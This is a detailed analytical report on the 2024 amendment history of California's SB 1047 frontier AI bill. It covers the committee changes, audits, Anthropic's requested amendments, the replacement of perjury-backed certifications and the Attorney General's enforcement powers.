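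The staff called their solution imperfect because they thought it gave advanced AI some of the protection that websites have under Section 230, the federal law that shields them from liability for what their users post. They also pointed out that the public information might itself have come from another advanced AI. Wiener agreed to keep working on the wording.

The committee widened the list of harms in one respect. Cyberattacks and autonomous crimes had counted only if they caused at least $500 million of damage, and now they also counted if they caused mass casualties. An attack on a hospital network that killed many patients would count even if it did little property damage.

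### 3 July: the Judiciary Committee's changes

The privacy committee did not treat its text as finished. Its staff recorded six matters on which Wiener had agreed to continue work. The text of 3 July, the ninth in FastDemocracy's list, dealt with some of them:

- Enforcement was to be restructured with the Assembly Judiciary Committee. The July text rewrote the clauses on lawsuits and remedies.
- Whistleblower protection was also for the Judiciary Committee, and the July text expanded it.
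- The exclusion for public information needed narrower wording. The July text excluded information only if it was accessible "from sources other than a covered model", which answered the staff's point about other AI systems.
- CalCompute was to move into California's university system. In July it was still with the Department of Technology.
- The new Board of Frontier Models, which would supervise the Frontier Model Division, needed a fuller structure. Its five seats stayed as they were.
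- The terminology needed cleaning up. The protocol clause in the July text still referred to "hazardous capabilities", a term the bill no longer defined.

The July text also changed the covered harms again. The June clause on autonomous conduct had applied to acts that would be a "serious or violent felony" if a person committed them. The new clause applied to any crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, including offences such as fraud, if the model acted with limited human oversight and the losses were large enough.

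For cyberattacks, the harm now had to result from a model "providing precise instructions". This excluded vague or general help but, read literally, it also excluded attacks that a model carried out itself. The enrolled bill corrected this omission by covering models "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting," an attack.

A new exclusion protected a developer whose model was part of a larger system but did not materially contribute to that system's ability to cause harm. By 3 July, the assessment and safeguards required before release also had to cover harms that a model enabled. The privacy committee's draft of those two clauses had mentioned only harms that a model caused, which could have left out most cases of people misusing a model.

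The July text took whistleblower protections further than any earlier version. The privacy committee's analysis had opened with "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a June 2024 open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies wrote that the companies had strong financial incentives to avoid oversight. The July text let employees report concerns to the state Labor Commissioner as well as the Attorney General. It protected them if they had reasonable cause to believe that an AI model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the bill did not cover the model and the employer had broken no law. Companies could not use employment terms to prevent such reports. Contractors and subcontractors too had to set up anonymous reporting channels and keep records of each report and response for seven years.

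This mattered because the bill relied heavily on developers' own accounts of themselves. An outsider could not easily tell from a safety protocol that a company had skipped its tests, but an engineer who worked on the model might know.

### Audits: from a certificate to a yearly report

Through 5 June, the bill required developers to audit their own compliance and involve third parties "as appropriate". The 20 June text removed those words, so audits had to include outside auditors. It also required developers, from 1 January 2028, to get a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model.

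The certificate requirement would have let a private auditor hold up a release. Releases would also have depended on the Frontier Model Division setting up the accreditation scheme. If the division had accredited no auditors by 2028, no developer could lawfully have released a new covered model. The requirement came closer to a licence than anything in the Senate's texts, although no official would have approved individual models. The committee's staff wrote that the bill did not create a state licensing regime.

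The July amendments removed the certificate and the accreditation scheme. Instead, from the same date in 2028, a developer had to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor had to follow best practices and write a report that assessed the developer's steps to comply, identified any violations, and examined internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real authority. The developer had to give the latest report to the Frontier Model Division with its annual certification.

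The auditor lost its strongest power, because an unfavourable report would no longer block a release by itself. In exchange, audits would take place every year and cover the company's conduct after release. The July text also deleted the general duty to conduct audits, so developers would have had no audit duty until 2028.

The 3 July amendments created the annual audit. One of the two rounds of amendments in August moved its start date two years earlier, to 1 January 2026, and the enrolled bill kept the audit with that date.

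### Which companies gained and which lost

The June and July amendments weakened the bill for some companies and strengthened it for others. The table below compares four invented developers under the Senate's last text and the text of 3 July. The first three pay $1 for every 10^18 operations. The fourth, a startup, trains its model after the price has fallen to 40 cents.

| Developer | Senate text of 16 May | Text of 3 July |
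|---|---|---|
| Frontier company: 3 × 10^26 operations, $300 million | Full duties, unless it could exempt the finished model | Full duties |
| Follower: 1.5 × 10^26 operations, $150 million, with a model weaker than one already exempt | Could claim an exemption before training | Full duties |
| Efficient developer: 3 × 10^25 operations, $30 million, matching a 2024 model trained with 10^26 | Covered, but could seek an exemption | No duties |
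| Later startup: 1.2 × 10^26 operations, $48 million | Covered, but could seek an exemption | No duties |

The rewrites made the bill somewhat stricter for frontier companies. A company could now train a model without first ruling out unreasonable risk, and it had more freedom in how it used outside guidance. But it could no longer exempt itself after testing, its employees could report more kinds of danger, and an independent auditor would examine its work starting in 2028. The stricter changes seem to outweigh the looser ones, because the earlier texts had left so much of the checking to the developer.

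The bill became much weaker for developers that trained models cheaply or efficiently, and this effect would have grown with time, but the privacy committee gave the state a way to respond. The Frontier Model Division could previously only issue guidance on which models the bill covered. From 2027, it would be able to change the computing thresholds by regulation, based on new evidence about which models were dangerous. Because this was a considerable power, the committee put the division under the new board, which had members from industry, academia and the open-source community and two members chosen by the Legislature.

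The division could use this power to exempt large models that had proved harmless, but it would have had trouble covering smaller ones, because a covered model also had to cost more than $100 million to train. If the division found in 2027 that models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could help people build weapons, it could lower the threshold to match. But at $1 for every 10^18 operations, such a model would cost only $50 million to train and would still not be covered. Lowering the threshold would work only while computing remained expensive. The division could not change the $100 million minimum, and the committee's staff acknowledged that the Legislature might have to if dangerous models became cheaper than that.

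## The August 2024 amendments and how they were negotiated

After the July amendments, SB 1047 went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which Buffy Wicks chaired. The committee could pass the bill, amend it or block it by holding it on the suspense file. Companies and investors therefore wrote to Wicks or to Wiener in the weeks before the committee's vote on 15 August. The resulting amendments followed many of the requests in a letter from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

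### Anthropic's proposal

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told Wicks that it did not support the bill as written but would if the Legislature made all the changes Anthropic proposed. If the Legislature made only some of them, the company "may or may not" support the bill.

Anthropic agreed that the largest developers should have a safety and security protocol, be honest with the public about it, and have an incentive to make it work. It already had a similar policy and had applied it to two product launches. It objected to letting the state set standards for these protocols and sue for large penalties before anyone had been harmed. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting their own policy, but the first launch still exposed many ambiguities in it. The company argued that a new state agency with no experience building such models could easily require the wrong precautions.

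Anthropic proposed to rely mainly on liability after a disaster. Developers would have to publish a protocol but could decide what to put in it. The state could act before any harm only if a developer failed to adopt, publish or follow a protocol, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. If a weakness in the protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic thought developers should have a duty to take reasonable measures because they can train a model to refuse to help a terrorist plan an attack, whereas a laptop manufacturer cannot stop a terrorist from using its product to plan one.

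This plan would have required little of a developer that dismissed the risks. Anthropic acknowledged that sceptics could choose not to guard against dangers they didn't believe in, "at their own peril". But a mass-casualty attack would mostly harm other people, and the developer could hardly compensate them. Rules set in advance avoid that problem only if the people writing them know which precautions work. Anthropic believed that in 2024 the companies knew this better than the state did, though it later told Newsom that more prescriptive rules could make sense in as little as two or three years.

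### Other letters

Venture capital investors opposed the bill. On 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a firm that backs many AI startups, told Wiener that the bill would hinder investment and create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" for a competitive industry. Four days later, the National Venture Capital Association's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) warned Wicks of "severe unintended consequences" and pointed to the more than 4,200 AI startups in California that had raised money since 2020. Very few of those startups could have spent $100 million on training a model, so the bill would have affected most of them only indirectly, for example if it discouraged larger companies from publishing weights that the startups used.

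Open-source developers shared that worry. *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* (Crouse, 2024) lists Clement Delangue, the head of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, among the bill's critics. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published an August letter to Wiener. Its writer supported some of the bill's provisions and cited a federal report on open models and a news story about Meta's decision not to release one of its Llama models in the European Union.

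Eight of California's 52 members of Congress signed a letter against the bill. According to Crouse, they thought it was too early to require standardised evaluations because NIST was still developing the standards. They also objected that the bill focused on large disasters and largely ignored existing problems such as misinformation and deepfakes. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two academics who pioneered deep learning, supported the bill, and Bengio defended it in *Fortune* on the day of the committee's vote.

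### What Anthropic got

The Appropriations Committee approved the amended bill on 15 August. Wiener said that the changes "do not reflect 100%" of Anthropic's requests but that he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments". The table compares the requests in the July letter with the California Legislature's final text.

| Anthropic's request | Outcome | What the final text provided |
|---|---|---|
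| Limit state action before any harm to missing or unfollowed protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Partly granted | Narrower civil penalties, but injunctions for any violation |
| Make the protocol's quality a factor in judging reasonable care | Granted | Quality was "relevant but not conclusive" |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division and let the Government Operations Agency only raise the size threshold | Partly granted | No Division, but the agency could move the computing threshold either way |
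| Drop uniform pricing | Granted | No pricing rules |
| Drop customer checks by cloud providers | Refused | Checks remained |
| Limit whistleblower protection to false statements and breaches of the protocol | Refused | Protection also covered other violations and dangerous models outside the bill |
| Expect less precise and reproducible test plans | Partly granted | Later deadline, but outsiders still had to be able to repeat the tests |
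| Make clear that outsiders may test a model before the developer has assessed it | Granted | An exemption for "reasonable evaluation" |
| Remove criminal penalties and references to perjury | Granted | Unsworn statements of compliance |
| Exclude US military and intelligence operations from critical harms, and drop the catch-all category | Refused | No such exclusion, and the catch-all remained |
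| Publish a redacted protocol instead of filing documents with the Division | Granted | Publication, with a copy to the Attorney General |
| Remove contractors from the whistleblower rules | Partly granted | Contractors could use the developer's reporting channel, but the rules still applied to them |
| Treat fine-tuning as creating a new model above $10 million or 10 percent of the original cost, whichever is greater | Partly granted | A $10 million minimum, without the 10 percent alternative |
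| Replace deletion of weights with secure storage of a few copies | Partly granted | No mention of deletion, but courts could order any appropriate relief |
| Allow 15 days to report safety incidents | Refused | 72 hours |

By this count, Wiener and the committee granted five requests in full and six in part, and refused four. Anthropic (2024) gave a similar assessment in a letter to Newsom on 21 August, describing the new bill as "halfway between" the original and its own version. It believed the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain.

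The letter also praised the bill for requiring companies to have a protocol "whose details are up to them". This somewhat overstated their freedom, because the final text listed nine things a protocol had to do, such as set out a testing procedure and the conditions for a shutdown. Developers could choose their own tests and safeguards but could not omit those subjects, so the bill remained more prescriptive than Anthropic had wanted.

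The August amendments had sources besides Anthropic. They also dealt with three promises Wiener had made to the Assembly privacy committee in June, on public information, the Board of Frontier Models and CalCompute. Calvin, writing for one of the bill's sponsors, attributed the end of uniform pricing to feedback from startups as well as larger companies.

Tech Policy Press' *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) summarised the package as five changes. One removed the Division, and the others concerned perjury, civil penalties before harm occurs, fine-tuning and the standard of care. All five answered complaints from industry, but several less prominent amendments added to developers' duties.

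### Removing the Frontier Model Division

Anthropic feared that the Frontier Model Division would have a broad, vague mandate and that its decisions would depend on its "opinions or political agenda".

The August amendments moved three of the Division's tasks to the Government Operations Agency, which oversees several state departments: updating the computing thresholds, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. An Assembly text from before August, in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, had already placed the Division inside this agency, so the amendments removed a specialised office but kept its main powers in the same agency. The agency had to issue new thresholds, guidance and auditing rules by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. If it missed the deadline for the thresholds, the original ones continued to apply.

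The change had little effect on the legal weight of the guidance. Since June, developers had only had to consider the Division's guidance, and the final text required the same for the agency's. But developers would now send their statements of compliance and incident reports to the Attorney General, whose office enforces all kinds of laws, and the bill did not require anyone there to review them. Developers would have a similar amount of paperwork and probably less expert scrutiny from the state.

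The Board of Frontier Models, which would have supervised the Division, now had to approve the agency's regulations and guidance before they took effect. The board grew from five members to nine. The governor would appoint five: one member from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each on AI safety, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Speaker of the Assembly would appoint two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee the other two members. Industry's share of the seats fell from one in five to one in nine. The larger board might have made the agency's rules better informed and harder to change quickly, but it created no direct work for developers.

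### Publishing protocols and audit reports

Under the July text, developers would have had to send their full safety protocols and audit reports to the Division. The August amendments instead required them to publish redacted copies "conspicuously" and send the same copies to the Attorney General. Developers could redact only what was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. If they materially changed a protocol, they had 30 days to publish the new version. They had to keep the full documents for as long as the model was in use, plus five years.

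Having to publish their protocols would have given developers more work and exposed them to more criticism. Researchers, journalists and competitors could have compared a company's protocol with those of other companies or with its own later conduct. Anthropic considered the requirement a major improvement because some companies still had no protocol and others had been vague about theirs.

But the state no longer received the full documents automatically. The Attorney General had to ask for them, and might not know when to ask if a developer had redacted the important part. Calvin expected audits to help ensure that developers redacted appropriately. Auditors could see the unredacted material, though the bill did not specifically require them to check redactions.

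### When to specify the tests

Until August, the bill required a developer to specify, before it began training a model, which tests it would run. Anthropic, which compared safety protocols to "wet clay", called this impractical because a training run can last several months, during which researchers may invent better tests or discover unexpected abilities in the model.

In the final text, the protocol had to set out a testing procedure before training, but the developer could wait until release to record the specific tests and their results. The developer had to record them "as and when reasonably possible", in enough detail for other people to repeat the tests.

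This made a developer's work easier and could have produced better tests. But it weakened a safeguard, because a company that specifies its tests in advance cannot easily drop one that its model fails. Suppose a developer planned five tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the model failed one. Under the old rule, a reader of the protocol could see if that test was missing from the results. The new rule covered only the tests "used in the assessment", so a developer could argue that the failed test had not been part of it. An auditor might still have noticed the omission, especially if the general procedure described that kind of test.

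### Rules for auditors

The August amendments replaced the voluntary guidance that the Division would have issued for auditors with binding regulations, which had to protect the integrity and independence of audits and be consistent with federal guidance. Auditors would face civil penalties for knowingly making a material misrepresentation in a report, or for intentionally or recklessly breaking the other audit rules. These changes partly met the Future of Life Institute's request for certified independent auditors, although the state still would not license them.

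The new rules applied directly to auditors, but developers would have faced higher fees and more thorough inspections as a result. Developers would also have had less time to prepare, because the August amendments moved the first audits from 2028 to 2026. The agency had until 2027 to issue its regulations, so the first auditors might have had only "best practices" to guide them, and the field had few of these.

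Anthropic worried that the agency might turn its optional safety guidance into something close to a requirement by telling auditors to check for it. Developers did not have to follow the guidance or an auditor's recommendations, but they had to undergo the audit. The agency would set the rules for the audit, and the auditor would assess compliance with all of the developers' duties, including those that required "reasonable care". Anthropic's best understanding was that the guidance would not become a requirement in this way, but it found the wording ambiguous.

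The penalty clause contained drafting errors. For misrepresentations by auditors, it cited the paragraph requiring developers to publish the audit report, which was the wrong one. The first error probably would not have mattered, since a knowing misrepresentation was also an intentional breach of the other audit rules. The clause's $50,000 limit for a first violation cited only the section on computing clusters, so the limit for an auditor's first violation was unclear.

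### Which harms a developer had to answer for

Earlier versions of the bill covered critical harms that a model caused or "enabled". The August amendments changed "enabled" to "materially enabled" and limited coverage to harms that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had caused or materially enabled.

Calvin explained the change with the example of someone who turns a safe model into a highly dangerous one. If that person could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, the original developer would not have materially enabled the harm. This situation would rarely have arisen, because few people could afford to build a model comparable to one that cost $100 million. The new wording would have mattered more where a model played only a minor part in an attack, such as translating messages.

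The amendment reduced developers' responsibility and restored part of a comparison that the privacy committee had removed in June. The August wording still covered the committee staff's example of a stabbing robot, because such a robot causes the harm itself. If a model only helped someone cause harm, a court would have had to decide whether the help was "material", a term the bill did not define.

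A second change to the definition made the bill stricter. The exclusion for public information now applied only if an "ordinary person" could reasonably find the information. Calvin gave the example of a model that combines obscure virology papers into instructions for a biological weapon. Its developer could no longer escape responsibility by arguing that every fact was already public.

### Prices and contractors

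Anthropic considered the uniform pricing rule, which also applied to cloud providers, unrelated to the bill's purpose. Removing it relieved companies of a duty without affecting safety. The rule had been section 22605, so the final text skips from section 22604 to 22606.

Anthropic complained that the whistleblower rules for contractors could apply to thousands of businesses, including food vendors. Under the August amendments, contractors no longer needed their own reporting channels, because their employees could use the developer's. Developers therefore had to handle reports from many more people. The amendments also let the Attorney General and the Labor Commissioner publish employees' complaints, with confidential details removed, if they thought this would serve the public interest.

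### The floor amendments of 22 August

The 19 August text contained the amendments that the Appropriations Committee had approved. That day, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged in a letter to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas that the bill was now clearer and more flexible, but they still saw "substantial problems" with its underlying design.

The Assembly amended the bill once more on 22 August, and the changes seem to have been small. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) reproduces that day's text with deleted and inserted words run together. The only visible deletions are in the list of board members, where the letters (A) to (G) replaced the numbers (1) to (7). Drafters reletter a list like this when they add numbered paragraphs to the same clause. The two paragraphs after the list contain rules on the members' independence and terms of office,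 so the Assembly almost certainly added those rules on 22 August. Additions elsewhere would not be visible in this text, so there may have been others.

Under these rules, board members could not take instructions from anyone, do work incompatible with their duties, or have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. The last condition would probably have kept employees with shares in OpenAI or Anthropic out of the industry seat. Members could serve at most eight consecutive years, but whoever appointed them could dismiss them at any time, which weakened their independence.

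None of this changed developers' duties. The floor amendments also kept the provisions that Anthropic had criticised to Newsom a day earlier, including the 72-hour deadline, the customer checks and the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions before any harm occurred.

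## Sworn certifications replaced by unsworn statements

Every version of SB 1047 required developers to tell the state in writing that they had met their duties. Until August 2024, they had to make at least one of these filings under penalty of perjury, so anyone who knowingly lied in it could go to prison. The August amendments kept the filings but removed the perjury penalty. Perjury does not cover honest mistakes, although startup investors had argued that the penalty could put developers in prison for them. The change therefore mattered mainly for executives who might sign something they knew was false.

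### The filings from February to July

The early texts contained three filings, all addressed to the Frontier Model Division:

- Before training, a developer that claimed an exemption (at first called a positive safety determination) had to certify the basis for it.
- After training, a developer whose tests showed that the finished model qualified had to certify its compliance and give the methods and results of those tests. It had to file within 90 days, and no more than 30 days after release.
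- Every year, the developer of a model without an exemption had to certify its compliance. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign.

The table shows which filings each text expressly placed under penalty of perjury.

| Text | Before training | After training or release | Every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February, 20 March and 8 April | Yes | No | No |
| 16 April and 5 June | Yes | Yes | Yes |
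| 3 July | No such filing | Yes | Yes |
| Final text | No such filing | No | No |

The February text treated the first two filings differently for no clear reason. The finding in either filing ended most of a developer's duties, and the second rested on test results, which a prosecutor could check more easily than a forecast about an untrained model. The official digest suggests a drafting error, because it mentioned perjury right after the annual certification, which the bill did not place under penalty of perjury.

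The omission mattered because a company developing the most capable models would probably not have claimed an exemption before training. It might then have signed nothing under penalty of perjury, while a company with a weaker model would have sworn to its reasons for claiming one. The amendments of 16 April added the words "under penalty of perjury" to the other two filings, according to the text linked on FastDemocracy.

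By 5 June, amendments had also extended the post-training filing to developers whose finished models did not qualify for an exemption. Companies with the riskiest models would therefore have had to swear to their test results too.

The 20 June amendments removed the filing before training along with the exemption. The 3 July text on FastDemocracy had two sworn certifications, one due within 30 days of a model's first release and one due every year. By then the annual certification also had to describe how the signing officer had verified the company's compliance, which would have given an investigator claims to check.

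### What counts as perjury

Under section 118 of California's Penal Code, perjury requires a wilful false statement about a material matter. A matter is material if it is likely to influence the official decision for which the statement is made. Whether a developer ran a required safety test would almost certainly be material. Section 126 sets the punishment at two, three or four years' imprisonment. A court cannot convict if the only proof that the statement was false is one witness's contradiction of it.

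### Could an honest mistake have meant prison?

In June, the startup incubator Y Combinator sent a letter against the bill to the chairs of the Assembly's privacy and judiciary committees. According to *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), Y Combinator argued that developers could go to jail for any misuse of their software, because they had to certify their compliance every year under penalty of perjury.

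Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* gave the example of a hacker with poor English who asks an AI model for a professional-sounding email that appears to come from a plant's IT director. The hacker uses the email to steal passwords but writes all the malicious code without the model's help. The group warned that the model's developer might still face a perjury investigation, and compared this to prosecuting Ford because a bank robber drove a Mustang.

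Wiener answered Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz in a public letter on 1 July, accusing them of "inaccurate, inflammatory statements", as Fortune (2024) reported. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) quotes the central part of the reply: "Good faith mistakes are not perjury." Wiener added that harms caused by a model and wrong predictions about its performance are not perjury either.

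Wiener was right about the law. In the phishing example, the developer would have certified facts about its own tests and safeguards. The hacker's later email could not make that certification false, much less show that the officer knew it was false when signing. The email might suggest that the safeguards were too weak, but that would be a matter for a civil suit against the company. A closer comparison is a car executive who certifies crash tests the company never ran.

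Forecasts are even harder to prosecute. An officer who certifies in good faith that a model's safeguards are reasonable has not lied if a researcher finds an easy way around them six months later. The vagueness that industry disliked in the bill would have helped the officer, since a prosecutor would have to prove that the officer *knew* the safeguards fell short of a standard as loose as "reasonable".

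Brookings also cites a critic who claimed the Frontier Model Division would have "police powers" to jail developers for doing AI research. The Division could advise the Attorney General about possible violations, but the bill gave it no power to prosecute.

Two narrower worries had more substance, and one concerned officers who signed without checking. Section 125 of the Penal Code treats an unqualified statement that a person does not know to be true as equivalent to one the person knows to be false. An officer who gave an unqualified assurance of compliance without reading any test records might therefore have risked a perjury charge, even without knowing of a particular failure. Signing without checking is still different from the honest mistake the critics described. A careful officer could also qualify the certification, which had to include an assessment of the risk that the company's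 safety protocol would not be enough.

Some people also warned, according to Brookings, that an ambitious prosecutor could use the perjury clause against developers. Even an investigation that ends without charges can be costly. Before almost any release at a large AI company, some engineer will probably have argued for more testing, and a prosecutor could present that advice as proof that the officer knew the safeguards were inadequate. County district attorneys can also prosecute perjury, so a developer could not rely on the Attorney General's restraint.

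The bill's early protection for good-faith errors would not have prevented this, because it did not mention criminal charges.

Brookings considered prosecutions unlikely because intent is hard to prove. It described the penalty of perjury as mostly a way to emphasise that a statement must be truthful, but thought that intentional lies about such large dangers might deserve criminal punishment.

### The final statement of compliance

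The August amendments renamed the certification a "statement of compliance" and made the Attorney General its recipient in place of the Division. The chief technology officer or someone more senior still had to sign it. The final text, also linked on FastDemocracy, required three things in each statement:

1. An assessment of the critical harms that the model or its derivatives might reasonably cause or materially enable, with the outcome of the developer's assessment before release.
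2. An assessment of the risk that following the safety protocol would not be enough to prevent those harms.
3. A description of how the signing officer had verified compliance, including the materials the officer reviewed, the testing that supported the statement, and contact details for any outsiders the developer had relied on.

The developer had to submit the first statement within 30 days of first using or releasing the model, and then another every year while the model remained in commercial or public use. Using the model only for training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance did not start the 30-day period. A derivative did not need its own first statement if the developer had already filed one for the original model.

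The final text required more than the July text in two respects. The deadline for the first filing ran from commercial or public release under the July text, but could run from internal use under the final text. If a company began using a model to work on its own software on 1 March and released the model on 1 June, its first filing would have been due by 1 July under the July text and by 31 March under the final one. The July text also did not specify what the first filing had to contain or who had to sign it, whereas the final text required the same contents and signature as for the annual statement.

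Other changes made the filing less useful. The July version required the developer to specify "the nature and magnitude" of possible critical harms, but the final text required only "an assessment" of them, which is harder to prove false. The Division would also have reviewed the annual certifications and published a summary of its findings, a job the final text assigned to no one. The final text also dropped the requirement to include the latest audit report, though the Attorney General would still have received a redacted copy separately.

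### Which laws on false filings still applied

Supporters of the bill said that existing law would still apply to false statements. Calvin wrote that the new statements "conform with existing law on the submission of false documents to a public agency". Brookings described that law as California's standard civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government. Neither Calvin nor Brookings named a statute. Tech Policy Press summarised the amendment as replacing criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones.

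The final text of SB 1047 created no penalty specifically for a false statement of compliance. It prohibited auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in their reports, but had no matching rule for the officer who signed the developer's statement. It also prohibited false or materially misleading statements about a safety protocol, but only where they already violated state law. The bill relied on other laws, which it expressly left in force, to cover lies in the compliance statement.

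One law that might still have applied is section 115 of the Penal Code, which makes it a felony to knowingly offer a "false or forged instrument" for filing in a public office. People usually associate that section with fake property deeds, and a court would have had to decide whether a statement of compliance was an "instrument". If it was, a developer's officers could still have faced prison for a knowingly false statement, even without the threat of perjury. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* was correct that the amended bill contained no criminal penalties, but the officers would still have been subject to the rest of the Penal Code.

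The other law that might apply is California's unfair competition law, which prohibits unlawful and fraudulent business practices. The Attorney General and district attorneys can use it to seek penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. One such penalty would be negligible for a company that had spent over $100 million training a model.

### An officer who knows that the company skipped a test

Suppose a developer's safety protocol requires outside experts to fine-tune its new model and test whether the altered version can help make a biological weapon. The experts are late, and the developer releases the model without the test. The chief technology officer knows this but signs a filing that reports full compliance.

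The 5 June text, linked on FastDemocracy, required the developer to test the finished model according to its protocol, then certify its compliance and test results under penalty of perjury. An officer who knowingly certified something false about a material matter, such as a test that never took place, would commit perjury even if the model never hurt anyone. To convict, a prosecutor would need evidence of what the officer knew, such as an email about the test being delayed. An engineer's word that the test never took place would not be enough by itself to prove the certification false, but missing test records could support it.

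Under the final text, the same officer could sign the same false claim without committing perjury. The company would still violate the bill by not following its protocol, and the Attorney General could seek a court order requiring it to run the test. But the bill's large civil penalties applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk, and the developer would pay them. Unless the release created such a risk, the officer would personally face little beyond possible dismissal or a charge under section 115.

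However, the officer would have been more likely to get caught under the final text, which required yearly outside audits that the 5 June text did not. The officer would also have had to describe the testing behind the statement. Leaving out the missing test might reveal that it had not been run, and inventing a result would create further evidence of dishonesty.

### How much deterrence the bill lost

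Brookings thought the change might not make much difference, because perjury convictions are rare. Few prosecutions were likely under the earlier texts, but executives might still have taken the threat seriously. A civil penalty comes out of the company's money, while a prison sentence falls on the person who signed. A cautious officer would ask to see the test records before swearing, and might refuse to sign if a test was missing. Safety staff could use that reluctance to get a release delayed, without involving a prosecutor.

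The final text kept some of this pressure by requiring a senior officer to sign and to explain how they had checked. A false statement would also have hurt the company's case after a disaster, when it would already have faced damages and civil penalties. In that situation, removing the perjury clause would have made the company only slightly more tempted to lie, although the officer would have escaped a perjury charge.

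The loss of deterrence was greater for lies discovered before anyone was hurt. Under the June texts, an officer who told such a lie could have faced years in prison, while the main remedy in the final text was a court order against the company. Audits made lies more likely to be discovered but did not replace the officer's personal risk of prison. Honest developers gained little legal protection, since a good-faith mistake in a certification had never been a crime, though they no longer had to worry that a prosecutor would doubt their good faith.

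## When the Attorney General could sue

After the August amendments removed the penalty of perjury, enforcement of SB 1047 depended mainly on lawsuits by the state Attorney General. Before those amendments, the Attorney General could seek a civil penalty for any violation, but could get most injunctions only if a model had caused harm or posed an imminent risk. The final text limited large penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk, and set no such condition on injunctions.

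### From "shall" to "may"

The bill as introduced required the Attorney General to sue suspected violators. An Attorney General with "reasonable cause to believe" that someone was violating the bill "shall commence a civil action". The 8 April text, which included the Senate Judiciary Committee's amendments, kept those words. Reasonable cause requires much less evidence than winning a case. Read literally, the clause would have forced the Attorney General to sue a company that had forgotten to publish its price schedule, which was also a violation.

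By 5 June, the bill provided that the Attorney General "may" sue after finding that a person was violating it. The version on FastDemocracy shows the words deleted that day next to their replacements, and this clause has no deleted "shall", so the change from "shall" to "may" was made in one of the three rounds of amendments between 16 April and 16 May.

The change formally weakened the bill, because an Attorney General with other priorities could now ignore a violation, but it may have done little harm in practice. Courts are reluctant to make public lawyers bring particular cases, and an office that had to sue over every lapse would have had less time for the serious ones. The change also gave companies more reason to admit mistakes to the state, because under the April wording an admission could lead to a lawsuit that no official had the discretion to drop.

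Both versions applied to a person who "is violating" the bill, so a developer could have argued that the Attorney General had no case once the violation ended. The July text removed this argument by listing unlawful acts, such as failing to comply with the developer's duties. It also let the Labor Commissioner sue over some whistleblower violations, a power the final text left out. No version gave people injured by a model a right to sue under the bill, though they could still bring an ordinary negligence claim.

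### How large a penalty could be

In every version of the bill, the maximum penalty was 10 percent of a base amount for a first violation and 30 percent for any later one. In February, the base was the cost of developing the model, excluding labour. The 5 June amendments changed it to the cost of the computing power used to train the model, at average cloud prices at the time of training.

Suppose a company used $200 million of computing power to train a model. Under the new base, the limits were:

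- first violation: 10% × $200 million = $20 million;
- each later violation: 30% × $200 million = $60 million.

If the company had also spent $100 million on data and preliminary experiments, the April base would probably have been $300 million, with limits of $30 million and $90 million. The new base lowered the maximum penalty but was easier to calculate, because a developer already had to estimate the same computing cost to find out whether the bill covered its model. Under the old base, the two sides could have argued for months about which experiments and data purchases belonged to which model.

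The bill did not explain how to count violations. If a developer wrote no safety protocol and then released a dangerous model, the state could have counted these as two violations and sought up to $80 million. The developer could have replied that the 30 percent limit applied only to companies that broke the law again after a court had penalised them. It was also unclear whether the penalty limit for a company that became a developer by fine-tuning someone else's model would be based on the cost of the fine-tuning alone or would also include the cost of the original training.

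The limits also depended on the size of the model, not the seriousness of the violation. Until August, a late filing and a reckless release carried the same maximum penalty, and only the judge's discretion could make the actual penalties differ. Even the maximum might have been small for a successful company, since $20 million would be four days' revenue if a new model brought in $5 million a day.

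Several clauses made it harder for developers to avoid paying. Courts had to hold affiliated companies jointly and severally liable if they had purposely and unreasonably arranged their structure to limit liability, such as by training a model through a subsidiary with no assets, and the arrangement would frustrate recovery. The state could then collect the whole sum from any of them. The July text, on LegiScan, added a ban on contracts that shifted a developer's liability to its customers in exchange for access to its products. The final text kept both rules. It also sent the penalties to a state law enforcement fund, so injured people would not have received that money.

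### Where the harm condition stood before August

The February and April texts let the Attorney General ask for "preventive relief", which included injunctions, restraining orders and an order to delete the model and its weights. A court could grant it only "in response to harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety". Penalties had no such condition, so an order meant to prevent harm was harder to get than a penalty. That seems backwards, but one possible reason is that deleting a model irreversibly destroys an investment of $100 million or more, while the penalty was capped.

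By June, the text defined the harm more precisely as death or bodily harm to another human, harm to property, or theft of property. This was much easier to meet than the bill's definition of critical harm, because modest property damage would have been enough.

Orders to shut down a model were in a separate paragraph with damages and did not require harm. The Assembly privacy committee's staff overlooked this in their June analysis, linked on FastDemocracy, which described both as available only after harm or an imminent risk. But for violations before 2026, the 5 June text barred courts from shutting down a model that posed no imminent threat, which suggests that they could shut down such a model for later violations.

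The rewrite of 3 July settled that a court could order a developer to modify, shut down or delete a model only if the model had caused harm or posed an imminent risk. The penalty paragraph still had no harm condition, so just before the August amendments, the bill allowed the state to penalise a developer for any violation from 2026 onwards.

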